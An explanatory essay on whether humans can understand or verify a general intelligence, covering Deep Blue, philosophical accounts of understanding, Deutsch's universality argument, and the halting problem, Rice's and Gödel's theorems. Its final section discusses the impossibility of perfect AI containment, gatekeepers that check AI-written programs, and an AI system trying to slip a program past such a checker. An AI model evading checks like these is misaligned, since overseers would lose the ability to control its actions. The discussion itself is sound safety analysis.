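# Can humans understand a general intelligence? Computability, formal verification and the limits of comprehension

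## What would it mean to understand a general intelligence?

A general intelligence is a system that can learn and reach goals across a wide range of tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the usual example. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists disagree about whether people could understand a machine of this kind, especially one far more capable than its makers. They disagree partly about minds and machines, and partly about what "understand" means. The word covers several achievements, and a person can have one without the others, as the builders of a chess computer found in the 1990s.

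### Deep Blue

In May 1997 Deep Blue, a machine built by a small team at IBM, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5. An earlier version had lost to him 4–2 the year before. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the machine chose a move. It searched ahead through the tree of possible moves and replies, and scored the positions at the ends of the branches by adding up values for roughly 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king or a rook on an open file. It then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move, and played the move with the highest resulting score. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, its 480 purpose-built chips examined an average of 126 million positions a second.

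Deep Blue's team wrote its code by hand. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), an online supplement to a book on the dangers of AI, uses Deep Blue as its example of a fully understood system, because anyone can take a snippet of the code and see what it does and how it relates to the rest. Explaining a particular move was harder. Horgan interviewed the engineers three weeks after the 1996 match for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. When a colleague suggested that they explain some of the machine's moves, Murray Campbell replied that this was hard because each came out of a search of something like 20 billion moves. The machine printed only the main line of its analysis.

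In *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (Spicer, 2006), Campbell recalls moves by the team's chess program that looked so wrong that the team assumed a bug. After a long investigation, they found that every alternative would have lost or made the position much worse. Knowing the code also didn't help anyone on the team play better chess. Campbell, the team's best player, said computers had surpassed him in about the early 1980s. Joseph Hoane, one of the programmers, told Horgan that any cheap commercial program could thrash him.

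Deep Blue's engineers could not foresee its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that a person who always knew where Deep Blue would play could play at least as well by making the same moves. Someone who writes a chess program better than themselves therefore cannot always predict its moves, at least without a machine's help. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) adds that the programmers still had justified confidence that the moves would tend to lead to a win.

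### Four achievements

*Understanding the principles* means knowing why a kind of system works at all. For Deep Blue, this takes only a few sentences to explain. A chess program with a rough scoring rule can play well if it looks far enough ahead. *Understanding the mechanism* means knowing what the parts of a particular system compute and how they produce its behaviour. For Deep Blue, this includes the chips, the thousands of features and how the main processor divided the work.

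*Predicting the behaviour* of a system means being able to say what it will do in a given case without running it. The outcome can be predictable even when the individual steps are not. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving the author to the airport. The passenger can predict the arrival without being able to predict any of the turns, or knowing the starting point, because the prediction is based on what the friend wants and how well the friend plans. Similarly, Deep Blue's engineers could expect it to win without being able to predict its moves.

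*Knowing that a property holds* means having good grounds, such as a checked proof, for believing that a system always or never does some stated thing. Deep Blue carried databases with the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces on the board, so its evaluations of those positions were certain. The grounds for expecting it to beat Kasparov were much weaker, since the 1996 version had lost to him. Campbell also told Spicer that a chess program can contain horrendous errors and still play reasonable moves because the search compensates for them, so good play did not prove that the code was correct.

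A simple program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order shows how different these achievements can be. One method, insertion sort, takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already arranged, as a card player sorts a hand. The principle is that the arranged part is always in order, so once no numbers remain, the whole list is in order. Anyone can predict that 3, 1, 2 will come out as 1, 2, 3 without having seen the program. But someone who knows every line of it cannot say which number will be in the 400,000th place halfway through sorting a shuffled list of a million without doing a long calculation.

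A person can also be sure that a sorting method works without knowing why it is built as it is. A sorting network is a fixed series of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two set positions and swaps them if they are out of order. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) bred small sorting networks by simulated evolution instead of designing them. By the zero-one principle, a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of numbers. Testing a network with sixteen inputs therefore takes 65,536 trials, and nobody has to understand the purpose of any single comparison. In an interview published by Web of Stories, a computer scientist recalls evolving sorting programs much more efficient than any he could write. He could see every line of their code, yet he concludes from the experience that people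 could evolve an artificial intelligence without quite understanding how it works.

TimSort, which Tim Peters wrote for the programming language Python in 2002, shows the reverse. Programmers knew its principles, could read its code, and made it the default sorting method in Java and on Android. In 2013, as de Gouw and de Boer recount, researchers trying to prove it correct found an error that could crash programs. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where the group worked, the crash required a large input sorted in a specific way, and an earlier attempt to fix the error had been wrong. Schmitt and Ulbrich, in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, then examined Java's other sorting routine and proved that it sorts correctly. They also found a mistake in the source code's explanation of the routine, a statement that should have stayed true on every pass through a loop but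 did not.

### Algorithms, proofs and short descriptions

An *algorithm* is a finite list of unambiguous steps that someone could follow without judgement, such as insertion sort or long division. A *Turing machine*, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, is an idealised device for carrying out algorithms. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For instance, a Turing machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the right-hand end, changing each 1 to 0 as it moves left, and stopping when it has changed the first 0 or blank to 1.

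The *Church-Turing thesis* holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can. No one can prove it as a theorem because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea, but every serious attempt to make that idea precise has produced the same class of computable functions. Deep Blue's search falls in that class, and so would a mind if its workings are computable.

*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) points out that the thesis leaves aside memory, running time and the length of the program. A person with unlimited time, paper and patience could therefore do things *in principle* that no one could do *in practice*, such as working through one of Deep Blue's three-minute searches by hand. At 126 million positions a second, Deep Blue would cover about 23 billion positions in that time. A person working through one position a second,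 without sleep, would need some 720 years.

Understanding by a *lone brain* also differs from understanding by a *group with tools*. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the IBM project, described the match to Horgan as one person using a brain against many people using a tool. The tool's makers also relied on each other's expertise. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chess chip, while Campbell, who worked on the scoring of positions, told Spicer that he did not know hardware design well. A profession with computers and a century to work might understand a machine that no one person could understand in an afternoon.

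A *formal proof* is a finite chain of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because the numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*, and their sum is 2(*a* + *b*), which is also twice a whole number. Because every step follows a stated rule, software called a proof assistant can check the chain, however long it is. *Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that a model of a system meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Writing the specification takes care. For a sorting program, it has to require that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input, since a program that always returned an empty list would meet the first requirement.

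The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object *x*, or K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because the short program "print 0 a million times" outputs it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ possible records of *n* tosses but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs that are more than 20 bits shorter, so fewer than one record in a million has such a program. The first million digits of π seem as disordered as coin tosses, but a short program can print them. No algorithm can find K(*x*) for every *x*, for reasons closely related to the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

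### What philosophers mean by understanding

Philosophers of science have mostly tried to say what understanding adds to knowing true facts. In one family of answers, close to James Woodward's work on explanation, understanding means grasping how things depend on one another, so that a person who understands can say what would have happened if something had been different. If Anyone Builds It uses a car's differential as an example. Someone who knows how its gears mesh can say how they will turn, and also knows that this knowledge stops applying when the teeth wear down and slip.

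Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks tie understanding to the ability to see a theory's consequences without working through a full calculation. In a simple example from *Belief in Intelligence*, a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute. We can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing all hundred turns. Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed that to understand something is to have compressed it into a compact representation from which one can recover the details as needed.

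The three accounts agree about the coin but disagree about Deep Blue. Its program is a tiny description of all the games it could ever play, so by the standard of compression its engineers understood it very well. They could also trace how a change in the value of some feature altered its play, although Spicer reports that Campbell called tracking down a bad move very slow and painful. But they could not predict its next move without doing the calculation, and a shorter program would not have helped. Whether people can understand a general intelligence therefore depends on which of these achievements counts as understanding.

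### Machines that people teach

Deep Blue was also an easy case in one respect, because people had written it. Near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed making a thinking machine by writing a simple program like a child's mind, instead of an adult's, and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He remarked that the machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing had thus described a machine whose behaviour people could partly predict without understanding its mechanism, the reverse of their situation with Deep Blue.

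Most of today's AI systems are much closer to Turing's pupil. A *trained network* is a large web of simple arithmetic units, called a neural network, whose numerical weights were set by an optimisation process and not by a person. To train one to read handwritten digits, engineers show it thousands of labelled images, and the process adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the errors. The engineers know the architecture and the learning rule. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this does not even begin to reveal what the individual weights do in a language model such as ChatGPT, where the mechanism behind one piece of behaviour might be spread across a thousand different places. There may be no short, complete description of such a model. The same page nevertheless holds that intelligence itself can be understood, much as people came to understand fire without being able to say which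 ember will float off first.

ChatGPT can at least answer questions on many subjects, whereas the chess program Deep Blue could not even play checkers, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe. They compare programs like Deep Blue to a bee that builds hives and a beaver that builds dams. Neither animal can learn to do the other's work, but a human can learn to do both by watching them. A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical general intelligence far more capable than any human. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* excludes Deep Blue from this category because it excels at only one thing.

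Engineers can list the situations a narrow program will encounter but not those a general one will, so it matters a great deal what kind of understanding is possible. Salamon and colleagues describe two possibilities. If efficient general intelligence follows from simple principles, people may be able to design systems transparent enough to be shown safe, even far above the human level. If it is a collection of special tricks, they should expect black boxes too complicated for proofs or for control in advance.

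Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an engineer who has no idea whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but who assures everyone that the design is very safe. They doubt that any other sort of guarantee is possible for a general intelligence working on unforeseen problems, absurd as this one sounds. Developers would have to inspect the design and verify what the system is trying to do. If they have trained a system whose workings they cannot read, they can only test it, and tests cover only the cases somebody thinks to try. The sorting algorithm TimSort was eleven years old when a failed attempt to prove it correct, not a test, led to an input that crashed it.

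## If a mind is computable, can a human follow it?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that humans could understand any idea that any mind could have. Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn think that human brains, like all organs, have limits, and that some truths probably lie beyond them. Both sides base their conclusions on the view that the mind is part of nature.

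### The argument from universal computers

In the *David Deutsch* episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked the physicist why AI systems will be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch's answer has two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

On the hardware side, he says that the brain is Turing-complete, which means that with enough time and memory it can run any program a Turing machine can run. In practice it can't run them all, because people die and some programs, such as one that finds the shortest route between a great many cities, can take longer than the age of the universe. But he thinks the brain's only limits are speed and memory, and people can increase both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

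Deutsch argues that if another creature had a special organ for understanding some concept, and we lacked that organ, it could only be another computer. It would communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed which signals to send would do the same job. If love depended on one part of the brain, for example, someone born without that part could have a replacement fitted.

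The software half concerns explanations. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch considers two limits a pessimist might have in mind. If we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we still couldn't understand some things with that help, then the world is not explicable, an idea he compares to a belief in the supernatural. He told Patel that no experiment could refute his view, since it is a philosophical theory, but he thinks anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why.

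The hardware half is better supported. The philosopher John Searle has objected that people always compare the brain to their latest machine, which was once the steam engine and is now the computer. Deutsch replies, in a passage Eliason quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, that a computer, unlike a steam engine, can simulate everything else. He told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that this is a claim about physics and could turn out to be wrong. If it is right, aliens could have computers that are faster or have more memory than ours, but those computers could not compute anything that ours couldn't, given enough time and memory.

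The argument also works without any theory of the brain, because it only requires that a person can carry out any program by hand, given enough time and paper.

No theorem supports the software half. Deutsch calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer. He allows that there might be intermediate levels of universality, though he knows of no plausible argument for them. Patel told him that between 21% and 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except for people with damaged brains. He said the others lack software, meaning knowledge, habits of thought and the wish to acquire them. He compared them to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

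Patel pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins who grow up in different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch answered that some factor nobody has measured, such as how adults respond to a child's appearance, might produce the same result. That is possible, but if he can explain every failure to understand as a software problem, it is hard to see what evidence would count against his view.

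### The case for permanent mysteries

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that our brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee's can't understand quantum theory. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees, arguing that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works rather than because it makes sense to them. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense if there are many universes, but few other physicists find this explanation compelling.

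The chimpanzee shows that a brain can lack a capacity altogether. Whether we are in the same position depends on whether chimpanzees are weak explainers or not explainers at all. Deutsch thinks animals are not explainers at all. He told Patel that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making matters worse temporarily to escape. Patel thought that a cat which works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle has some creativity, and that if a cat's creativity can have bounds, so can ours. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) raise the possibility that other animals are like adding machines, which have rigid limits, while humans are like computers, which people can keep extending.

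Chomsky (2014) makes a more general argument in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, where a *mystery* is always a mystery for some species. No amount of training will teach a rat to run a maze that depends on prime numbers, because it lacks the concept. The genes that give us arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects our mental capacities to be limited in the same way. He calls this a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology. It may well be one, but we can't tell from it where the limits are or whether any computable mind lies beyond them. Chomsky also notes that humans can't navigate as ants and bees do, but can sometimes match them with instruments.

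In Chomsky's history of physics, Galileo and his successors thought they understood something when they could model it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Chomsky says scientists gradually gave up on making the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. People can therefore calculate a planet's motion very accurately without understanding it in the way Galileo wanted.

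Fodor argued that every finite cognitive system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent. Since the brain is such a system, he concluded, there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (quoted in Boudry et al.). The argument doesn't depend on evolution, so it would apply equally to a superintelligence.

McGinn has given the most detailed account of *cognitive closure*, in which a question has a natural answer that a certain kind of mind cannot reach. In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), he imagines intelligent beings who can conceive of gaps between objects but not inside them. It is a deep mystery to them how anyone can compress an object or cut it in two. The answer is that matter consists of atoms with space between them, but they can't form that idea.

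McGinn distinguishes closure from *bias*, where a mind is merely badly suited to a question. For example, if our inborn language faculty could not handle a language, we might still learn it slowly by working out its rules as a scientist would. McGinn is inclined to think that the great problems of philosophy are closed to us, partly because he thinks the mind consists of specialised modules. The philosopher Diana Pérez finds his arguments from modules inconclusive.

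McGinn also has a conjecture about which questions are closed to us. He thinks people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which these combine, a method he calls "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", or CALM. He claims that nobody can understand consciousness this way. Boudry and colleagues object that the conjecture is speculative and has little connection with current cognitive science.

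Even if McGinn is right, humans may be able to understand a computable mind. A Turing machine only combines symbols by fixed rules, which is the kind of process he thinks we can understand. Whether the machine was conscious might remain a mystery, but how it computed its answers would not have to. The machine might still be too large for us to follow, since McGinn accepts that even a general-purpose learner with no modules could find some questions too complex to answer.

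### Tesseracts and swamps

Boudry and colleagues think the pessimists have confused several kinds of limit. They distinguish *representational access*, the ability to develop an accurate scientific representation of something, from *imaginative understanding*, an immediate, intuitive grasp of that representation. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Each corner can be given four coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners that differ in one coordinate, so four edges meet at each corner. Every edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Mathematicians can work this out, but probably none of them can picture a tesseract as they can picture a cube.

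McGinn's evidence that we will never have a theory of consciousness is largely that thinking about it bewilders us. This shows at most that we lack imaginative understanding. Quantum mechanics also bewilders us, yet it is an extremely accurate theory.

The second confusion is between *bare* and *scaffolded* brains. Nobody can model the climate in their head, but scientists can do it with mathematics, computers and colleagues. The third is between *hard* and *soft* limits. Boudry and colleagues expect that if science ever reaches a limit, progress will gradually slow instead of stopping suddenly. Intuition can also improve. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to calculate even trivial results, but experts can often estimate the answer before calculating it in detail.

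They place the burden of proof on the pessimist, who has to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring us any closer to solving a supposed mystery. They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that a species used to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although our brains have hardly changed since.

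The first distinction seriously weakens McGinn's case, but the argument about the burden of proof is less persuasive. Pessimists could not meet that burden even if they were right, because nobody can examine every tool that people might invent. The example of the aliens' mistake is also picked with hindsight, since we can list the strange theories that people came to understand but not those that nobody has conceived. McGinn's imaginary beings could be proud of their science too. Boudry and colleagues accept that some theories may never be fully comprehended, and call pessimism premature. This is a fair criticism of confident pessimism, but it leaves the question open.

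A soft limit can also be as final as a hard one. Suppose each step towards understanding some machine takes twice as long as the one before. No step is impossible, but if the first takes a day, the thirtieth takes nearly 1.5 million years.

Trained networks pose a different problem for the idea of representational access. The engineers who build a network have a complete and accurate record of its weights and can find its output by running it, but no one can look at billions of weights and derive what the network will say about the French Revolution. By contrast, a mathematician can derive the number of edges of a tesseract from its definition in two lines. A representation can be a theory whose consequences people can work out, or it can be a full copy of the thing, which is accurate but may explain very little.

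### A language model worked by hand

Someone with a full copy of a neural network can, in principle, work through its calculations with a pencil. Mistral Large 4, a language model from October 2026, uses about 49 billion weights (its active parameters) to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a token requires about 98 billion operations. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep, would need about 3,100 years to produce one token and about 1.55 million years to produce a 500-token answer.

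If all eight billion people on Earth shared the work perfectly, a token would take them about 12 seconds, and the whole answer about an hour and forty minutes. In practice they would take much longer, because the model does its arithmetic in layers, each of which depends on the results of the one before, and people would spend most of their time waiting and passing numbers around. The weights alone, written out at 500 to a page, would fill 98 million pages. But a patient schoolchild could do each of the sums, and Deutsch is right that people could carry out the whole computation.

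None of the eight billion people doing the arithmetic would understand the model's mechanism merely by taking part. Someone who multiplies 0.31 by −1.7 and passes on the result learns nothing about the French Revolution, not even that it was the subject. Someone who reads the finished answer might understand it very well, but would not know how the arithmetic produced it.

Searle described a smaller version of this case in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes back other characters. These answers are good enough to convince a Chinese speaker outside that someone inside speaks Chinese, but the person doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

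A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally, and still not know any Chinese. This did not convince his critics, who could say that the system was now inside the person's head.

This dispute hardly affects whether humans can understand a computable mind, because both sides agree that following the rules doesn't teach the person Chinese, even if the whole system understands it. One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes this point against Deutsch's use of Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The important results Einstein wrote down went back into his brain, where he could reason with them, whereas in the hand-worked language model each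 result goes to the next person in line.

The person in the room could stop answering questions and study the rule book. They might find that certain rules apply only to questions about numbers, and change one to see what goes wrong. They would then begin to understand the mechanism, but being able to follow every rule doesn't guarantee that they would ever understand all of it.

### Executing and grasping

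Deutsch doesn't claim that running a program is the same as understanding it. As another commenter in that discussion observes, he wouldn't have needed a separate argument about explanations if he did. Eliason quotes him as writing "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it", which makes programming a requirement for understanding but doesn't imply that someone who can run a program understands it. Turing universality therefore establishes what people can execute, but the claim that they can also understand it depends on Deutsch's guess about explanation.

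Conversely, a person can understand something about a number they could never compute. The Ackermann function A(*m*, *n*) is a simple rule for combining two whole numbers that produces enormous results. A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits, and nobody could ever write out A(5, 5), but we can work out its last digit. A(5, 5) is 3 less than a tower of powers, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. Every such tower with at least three 2s ends in 6, because its exponent is a multiple of four, and 2⁴ = 16, 2⁸ = 256, 2¹² = 4,096 and so on all end in 6. So A(5, 5) ends in 3.

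Another objection is that finite memory turns a difference of degree into one of kind, because every real brain or computer has some programs it can't fit. Deutsch's defenders reply that people can make more memory whenever they need it. Extra memory, such as paper, solves the storage problem, but it does not help much with seeing what follows from an explanation, because a person has to keep the main parts in mind together. One commenter points out that he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic in kindergarten, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and could not have rebuilt any of it once he forgot it.

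The same commenter agrees that he might understand anything if someone added hardware to his brain slowly enough for it to become part of his mind. But that future person could not come back and explain what he knew to his present self. Deutsch counts the enhanced person's understanding as human because people can extend themselves. That may not satisfy someone who wants to know whether people could understand a superintelligence with the brains they have now.

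A small memory can still be enough to work with something very large. With ten digits and a rule about their position, a child can write a number of any size without needing a new symbol for each larger amount. Similarly, a mathematician can follow a proof hundreds of pages long by checking one part, remembering only its conclusion, and using that as a single step in the next. This works when a large thing divides into parts that people can understand separately. No brain like ours could follow an explanation in which a million quantities all affected one another and could not be grouped, even if a child could do each step of the arithmetic.

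## What do the halting problem, Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem rule out?

Some limits would remain even for a person with unlimited memory, paper and time. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that certain collections of questions have no method that answers them all. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what a program does. Some writers think these theorems settle whether people can control or predict an advanced AI. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* counts them among the results that prove containment impossible. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from them that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. The theorems are beyond doubt, but they are about whole classes of programs or statements, and the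 dispute is over what they imply for a single machine.

### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually stops. Solving the halting problem would require one algorithm that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input. Turing proved that no such algorithm exists. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a proof of a few lines, roughly as follows.

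Suppose someone has written the algorithm, D. We can use D to write another program, G, which takes the text of any program as input. G first runs D to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. If D outputs "halts", G loops forever. If D outputs "doesn't halt", G stops at once.

Suppose G is run on its own text. If D outputs "halts", G loops forever, so D is wrong. If D outputs "doesn't halt", G stops, so D is wrong again. D was supposed to be right about every program, so no such algorithm can exist. The proof doesn't depend on how D works, so it would still apply if D were a computable superintelligence.

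The halting theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program halts. It doesn't imply that there is a particular program whose halting nobody can determine. For any one program and input, a correct algorithm trivially exists, because either the one that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "doesn't halt" is right. We may not know which, but only a class of questions can be undecidable in this sense.

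We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but no method can confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never will. If such a method existed, we could run it alongside the program until one of them finished, and that would solve the halting problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states the general rule that a class is decidable exactly when one program can confirm every member and another can confirm every non-member.

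Pérez-Acle applies this to a gatekeeper that approves or rejects programs written by an AI assistant. Suppose a program must never open a certain safe. The gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by watching programs run, but no method can confirm that every safe program is safe. In one example, a program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

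Anyone who can program can understand every line of the Goldbach program and its purpose, but nobody knows whether it will open the safe. Undecidability restricts two of the four things people call understanding, namely predicting a system's behaviour and knowing that a property holds. It has much less to do with the other two, understanding the system's principles and understanding its mechanism.

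### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the word "yes". The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a thousand characters, which an algorithm can check by counting.

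If an algorithm R could decide which programs add one to every number they receive as input, we could use R to find out whether any program M halts on any input *w*. We would write a program N that takes a number *y* and first runs M on *w*, ignoring the output. If that run finishes, N outputs *y* + 1.

If M halts on *w*, N adds one to every number it receives. If M never halts on *w*, N never gets past its first step and outputs nothing. We could therefore use R's output on N to decide whether M halts on *w*. Since no algorithm can do that for every M and *w*, R can't exist. The same argument works for other properties if we replace the adding step with a program that has the property, or with one that lacks it if programs that output nothing already have it.

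*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) reports proofs of both theorems that avoid self-reference, checked in the proof assistant Rocq. Turing's proof, by contrast, runs a program on its own text, which can make the result look like a trick that affects only very strange programs. The new proofs start from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians originally proved that this problem is undecidable by connecting it to the halting problem, so the full chain of proof still includes self-reference. However, polynomial equations are ordinary mathematical objects, defined without reference to programs.

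### Gödel's first theorem

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. It applies to any system that is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, as long as an algorithm can list the system's axioms and they are strong enough to prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. For any such system, there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. Gödel's own proof needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser later showed that consistency is enough.

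A version of Gödel's theorem follows from the halting problem, if we assume that everything the system proves is true. Suppose the system could prove, for every program and input, either that the program halts or that it doesn't. An algorithm could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled the case. This would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. So for some program and input, the system proves neither statement. The program never halts on that input, because if it did, the system could prove it by writing out each step of the run.

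Gödel's theorem rules out a single formal system that settles every question about whole numbers. But a statement that can't be proved in one system may be provable in another. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is that certain sequences of whole numbers always come back to zero, though they grow enormously at first. It can't be proved from the standard axioms for arithmetic, but it has a short proof in set theory. Set theory, if it is consistent, also leaves some questions about whole numbers unsettled. Nobody has shown that any particular true statement about whole numbers is unprovable from all acceptable axioms, and Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that such a statement exists.

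### The program that computes and then does harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to argue that nobody can build a perfect safeguard against a superintelligence. They imagine an algorithm called Harm, which takes any program R and any input D and reports whether running R on D would harm humans. For a superintelligence, D would be the state of the world. A second algorithm, Control, would allow R to run only if Harm reported that it would not harm humans.

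The proof then uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I for that machine. HaltHarm first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world so that this step can't hurt anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm does something that harms people. It therefore harms people if and only if T halts on I. An algorithm that could always tell whether HaltHarm was dangerous could also tell whether any Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do, so Harm can't exist.

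Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. If a machine will run whatever program it receives, predicting what it will do on every possible input is as hard as predicting what every program will do.

They conclude that the best anyone can hope for is a method with a small but positive error rate. They don't think formal verification can help, because it works only on restricted kinds of programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. A superintelligence that worked on epidemics, poverty or climate change would need to be free of those restrictions.

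*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers only have to judge the programs they build, not arbitrary ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

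A countdown program supports this reply. It takes a whole number *n* that is zero or more, subtracts one repeatedly while *n* is greater than zero, and stops when *n* reaches zero. It always halts, because *n* goes down by one each round and never goes below zero, so the program stops after exactly *n* rounds. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, even though the halting problem is undecidable. If someone gave HaltHarm the countdown as its first step, we would know that it was dangerous and could block it.

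A second loop halves *n* if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops when *n* reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it reaches 1. It has stopped for every starting number that anyone has tried, but nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, which is that it always stops. A designer who needs a guarantee that a program will stop can use loops like the countdown, in which some quantity decreases towards a fixed minimum, and avoid loops like the second one. Engineers who prove properties of real software do much the same.

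Hard cases can also be solved one at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with busy beavers, which are the Turing machines that write the most symbols before halting, among machines with the same number of states. The five-state record-holder takes 47,176,870 steps to write 4,098 symbols. When their article came out, nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever halt. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all of them, and a proof assistant checked the result. But no algorithm finds the busy beaver for every number of states.

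CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to. People can in principle run any program too, but their choices usually have some logic.

People can prove some properties of a system even if it runs arbitrary programs. A web browser runs scripts written by strangers, and nobody can decide in general what those scripts will compute. But the browser gives them no command for deleting the user's files, so we can verify that no script will delete a file by checking the browser instead of every possible script. The same approach could work for an AI system whenever people can say which actions it must never take and can put a barrier they trust between the system and those actions. It is much harder to apply to harms that come from ordinary actions, such as persuasive writing.

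The reply has limits, which CSER acknowledges. A program may be so complex that nobody can predict its consequences in practice, even if no theorem rules out predicting them. Restrictions may also make a system less useful, as Alfonseca and colleagues fear, although computability theory doesn't measure how much. And developers benefit from being able to choose a design with provable properties only if they choose one. Training a large network doesn't usually produce a system that is easy to prove things about.

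The theorems do not show how often the hard cases would arise. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs, along with some built to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about an AI system that is trying to get a program past the checker, because such a system would not pick its programs at random.

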